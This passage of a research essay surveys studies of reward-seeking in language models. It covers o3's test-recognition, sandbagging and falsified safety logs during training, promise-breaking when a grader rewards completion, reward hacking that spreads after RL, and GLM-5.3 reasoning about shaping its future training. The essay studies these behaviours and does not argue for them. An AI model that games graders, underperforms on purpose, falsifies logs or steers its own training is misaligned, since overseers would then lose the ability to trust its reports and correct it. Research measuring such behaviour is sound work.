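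A second language model read o3's written reasoning at successive checkpoints and flagged metagaming, which became more common in tests of both alignment and capabilities. The share of samples in which o3 explicitly said that a task looked like an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% in the alignment tests and stayed at zero in the capabilities tests. In a test where the model could falsify safety logs, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend.

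One test gave the model a reason to misreport its own survey answers to a safety board. The model reasoned more about oversight and reward as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated and ended close to where it began. This doesn't show whether the description gap would have changed. A model that misreports half the time could be choosing at random or responding perfectly to something that differs between attempts, and its average rate would be the same in both cases.

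A test of sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose, offers a more useful comparison. A high score prevents the model's deployment in the original version, while a low score does in the altered version. Reasoning about being in an evaluation increased during training only in the original version. If the model had formed a habit of discussing tests whenever a prompt mentioned one, the increase should have appeared in both. So a description that includes incentives predicts the reasoning better than this habit does. But this result concerns what the model wrote, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell from the reasoning why the model took misaligned actions.

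Later training changed the picture again, and not always in the same direction:

| Test | Metagaming, late capabilities training | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late capabilities training | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Sandbagging | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

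The fall in the log test could mean that the model had learned to be honest for its own sake, or that it had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

The researchers later built a toy environment in which the prompt asks for one kind of number while a hint indicates that the other kind earns reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released model did, across different wordings of the instructions. It still followed the hint some of the time when the prompt explicitly described doing so as misaligned. "Does what earns reward" predicts these choices better than "does what the prompt asks". But a rule about following hints would take no more words to state, and one small task can't show which description fits the model's other behaviour.

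### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, came closest to the measurement this procedure calls for. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. Whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act alike, so the researchers changed those beliefs:

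1. Make two copies of a checkpoint.
2. Train one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one option and another authority prefers the opposite. Train the other copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they choose each option.

The other authority was either the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, EU law. The documents described only the authorities' preferences, never an AI model's behaviour, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Most of the options concerned coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. In early trials the documents described one authority at a time, which failed because the models generalised that authority's preferences to the others.

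Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models they had trained, each to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in nearly every case. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

They then applied it to four o3 checkpoints from the capabilities training, with 36 copies of each and 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly against every other authority. This increase was large in two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain in the other two. The checkpoints' behaviour changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

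Their score is the difference in log odds,

Δ = ln[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂ / (1 − R₂)],

where R₁ is how often one copy chooses an option when the grader prefers it, and R₂ is how often the other copy chooses it when the grader prefers the alternative. This can't be converted into a description length without knowing the rates themselves. Rates of 10% and 1% give a Δ of about 2.4, and so do 77% and 23%. But knowing the grader's preference saves only 0.03 bits per choice in the first case and 0.22 in the second.

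For one experiment the rates are available. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. In one copy the documents had the grader rewarding task completion and OpenAI's leadership wanting honesty, and in the other copy the reverse. We can use the results to compare a fixed habit of breaking promises with "does what the grader rewards", giving each a single rate:

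| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Habit (bits per choice) | Goal (bits per choice) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.90 | 0.98 | −0.08 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 1.00 | 0.50 | +0.50 |

By this calculation, the gap changes sign between the two checkpoints. With about 300 attempts for each rate, the totals are roughly −46 and +299 bits, so the few bits needed to name the goal don't change either sign.

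The early result depends on the model of mistakes, as it did for the triangle and the mouse. The early checkpoint usually kept its promises whatever the grader preferred. A goal-based description can include that tendency if it uses a separate mistake rate for each belief. It then saves 0.02 bits per choice over the habit at the early checkpoint and 0.50 at the late one, so the saving rises steeply but there is no crossover between the two checkpoints. I would put more weight on the rise than on the change of sign.

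The promise experiment also can't distinguish the goal "please the grader" from "defy OpenAI's leadership". The grader and the leadership always disagreed in it, so both goals predict the same choices. The coding-style results count against defiance, because those for conflicts between the leadership and users changed little during training.

These results are better evidence for a goal than a rise in any one behaviour would be, because a preference for what the grader rewards appeared in quotation marks, loops and broken promises, and in a further test on falsifying logs. But they come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The documents also had side effects. At the early checkpoint, both versions reduced broken promises to well below the original rate, probably by making honesty more prominent. The recipe also took a lot of adjustment, so if it produced no effect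 in a new model, it would be unclear whether the model or the recipe was responsible.

### After a model learns to exploit its reward

A narrow trick for passing tests is a habit. If learning the trick also changes unrelated behaviour, a goal may describe the result more briefly. Højmark and colleagues cite 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues showing that rewarding a model for behaviour its developers didn't intend can lead to wider misalignment.

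They ran their own test on two models that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained by reinforcement learning until the models cheated on programming tasks. When the grader's preferences about loops changed, the original gpt-oss-120b changed its choices by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 2 and 15. The documents never mentioned the tricks the models had learned. A model with the goal of pleasing the grader should change how it writes loops when the grader's preferences change, but a model with only a habit of tampering with tests should not.

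The comparison covers only the models before and after training, so it can't show whether the sensitivity came before, with or after the cheating. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in sensitivity could give early warning of reward hacking, but they haven't tested this during a training run.

Models can start reward hacking by imitation. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) built an environment that records both whether a program passes its tests and whether its answer is mathematically correct. When 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained reward hacking, models learned it, and it resurfaced during reinforcement learning and spread beyond the original kind of task. Learning it at first required no goal, since the models copied what they had seen. A narrow habit doesn't explain the spread as easily, but a broad one, such as "look for a shortcut", would also spread.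 Khalifa and Khan measured how often models cheated, but to tell whether a goal or a rule describes the behaviour better, they would also have had to change what the models believed about the reward.

These experiments also need a control for the general effects of extra training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used 103 programming problems with faulty tests, and trained a comparison model in a version of the environment without the loopholes. Its main result was that training on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour did not prevent the wider misalignment. A belief implanted this way may therefore change some behaviour but not the rest, which could make a model look less reward-seeking than it is.

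### Sudden changes that need no goal

Reinforcement learning can make a habit spread abruptly without any change in what the model is trying to do. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows a formula from population genetics to predict this. If a behaviour appears in a share π of attempts, each batch of training changes its log weight by

Δθ = κη · π · Ā,

where Ā is the behaviour's average advantage in reward and κη is a constant of the training method. Advantages average zero over all attempts. So if the behaviour scores g standard deviations above the alternatives, Ā = g(1 − π), and the push is proportional to π(1 − π). That is about 25 times larger when the behaviour appears in half of attempts than when it appears in 1%. Applying the same formula to the alternatives, we calculate that going from 1% to 10% takes about 3.6 times as long as going from 10% to 90%.

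A developer would see little change for a long time, then a rapid change, even though the behaviour's advantage had stayed constant. The Beam developers found that combining a behaviour's starting rate with its advantage predicted its later course better than the starting rate alone. Such a forecast would be a much stronger baseline to compare the goal against than a fixed rate is. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

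The two explanations do differ in one prediction. A habit that training has selected stays until further training removes it, even if the grader's preferences change, whereas a model that pursues reward changes its behaviour as soon as its beliefs about the grader change. The experiments with invented documents therefore reveal more than a curve of how often a behaviour occurs.

Emergent misalignment is another candidate for a sudden transition. It is the spread of harmful behaviour from narrow training data, which Nghiem and colleagues monitored. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-weight model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At every 25th checkpoint they collected 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions, and a second language model scored the answers for alignment and coherence.

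The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and then to resist the second round of bad advice, but the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths of the answers, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round could misalign the model again.

They also looked for a transition in the weights by measuring how sharply their path turned during fine-tuning. The path turned sharply around step 200 of the first phase but not in the later phases, even though safe training had reversed the model's behaviour in between. Nghiem and colleagues likewise found that harmless fine-tuning can move a model's activations a long way, though the pattern across their seven directions still separated harmless runs from dangerous ones.

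The effect of answer length suggests that part of this behaviour is a superficial habit. But neither study can test whether a habit or a goal describes the behaviour better, because the eight questions don't give the model a choice between outcomes, and a misaligned answer could come from a consistent aim, an imitated character or a style that happens to sound harmful.

### Reasoning about future training

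A goal may also extend beyond the current task. In October 2026, Højmark and Newman reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its actions might shape future models. For example, it considers that training might reinforce a misaligned action and make similar ones more likely later. This reasoning was unprompted and appeared in tasks that mentioned neither training nor future models.

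In their examples, the model seemed to protect goals it thought its developers wanted. They warn that the same reasoning could help a model preserve bad goals by behaving well throughout training. Their best guess is that this reasoning grew out of thinking about grading and reward during reinforcement learning.

A model might give up reward now to influence what training does to it. The goal "does what the grader will reward" would then be the wrong description. The model might score badly on that goal and look less goal-directed, even though it was still pursuing a goal, only a longer-term one. To detect this, the goal-based class would need candidates with different time horizons, and the tasks would need cases where immediate reward and later effects favour different actions.

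The GLM-5.3 findings can't show whether such a goal describes the model's choices. Højmark and Newman found the reasoning while reading transcripts of ordinary tests, and a model could habitually write about training without this affecting its actions. To find out, researchers could change whether the model believes its outputs will be used in training and see whether its actions change. Højmark and Newman argue that this kind of reasoning needs study throughout training, because that is when it matters most.

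### When the model recognises the test

Keeping the same tasks at every checkpoint was a safeguard for the mouse, but it works less well for a model that can tell it is in a test. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, the model sides with users because it expects graders to reward that. In another, it decides the grader's stated preference is a trap and follows OpenAI's leadership instead. Their method tries to avoid this problem by teaching the model preferences through documents instead of stating them in the prompt.

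The gap can shrink just because a model gets better at recognising tests. Suppose a model follows the grader's apparent preference 90% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test, and 10% of the time when it does. If it recognises 2% of tests, using the goal to predict its decisions saves 0.48 bits per decision over a coin flip. If it recognises 20.6%, the proportion of o3's samples that mentioned an alignment test late in capabilities training, the saving falls to 0.17. A developer would mistake the model's improvement at recognising tests for a fading goal.

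Scoring recognised and unrecognised tests separately would help, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always show that it has recognised a test. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8, which found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

Data from ordinary use can partly show how typical the tests are. In the impossible coding task, 58.3% of the released o3's samples contained metagaming. In samples of real traffic, Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01% of internal conversations with OpenAI's coding tool Codex and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. The traffic rates come from different models and a stricter check, so the exact ratio means little, but the large gap suggests that alignment tests draw out far more of this reasoning than everyday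 use does. Developers could also score the same predictors on choices from ordinary traffic, but most of those choices would probably satisfy the grader, the user and the developer alike, so developers would learn little about which of them the model is trying to please.
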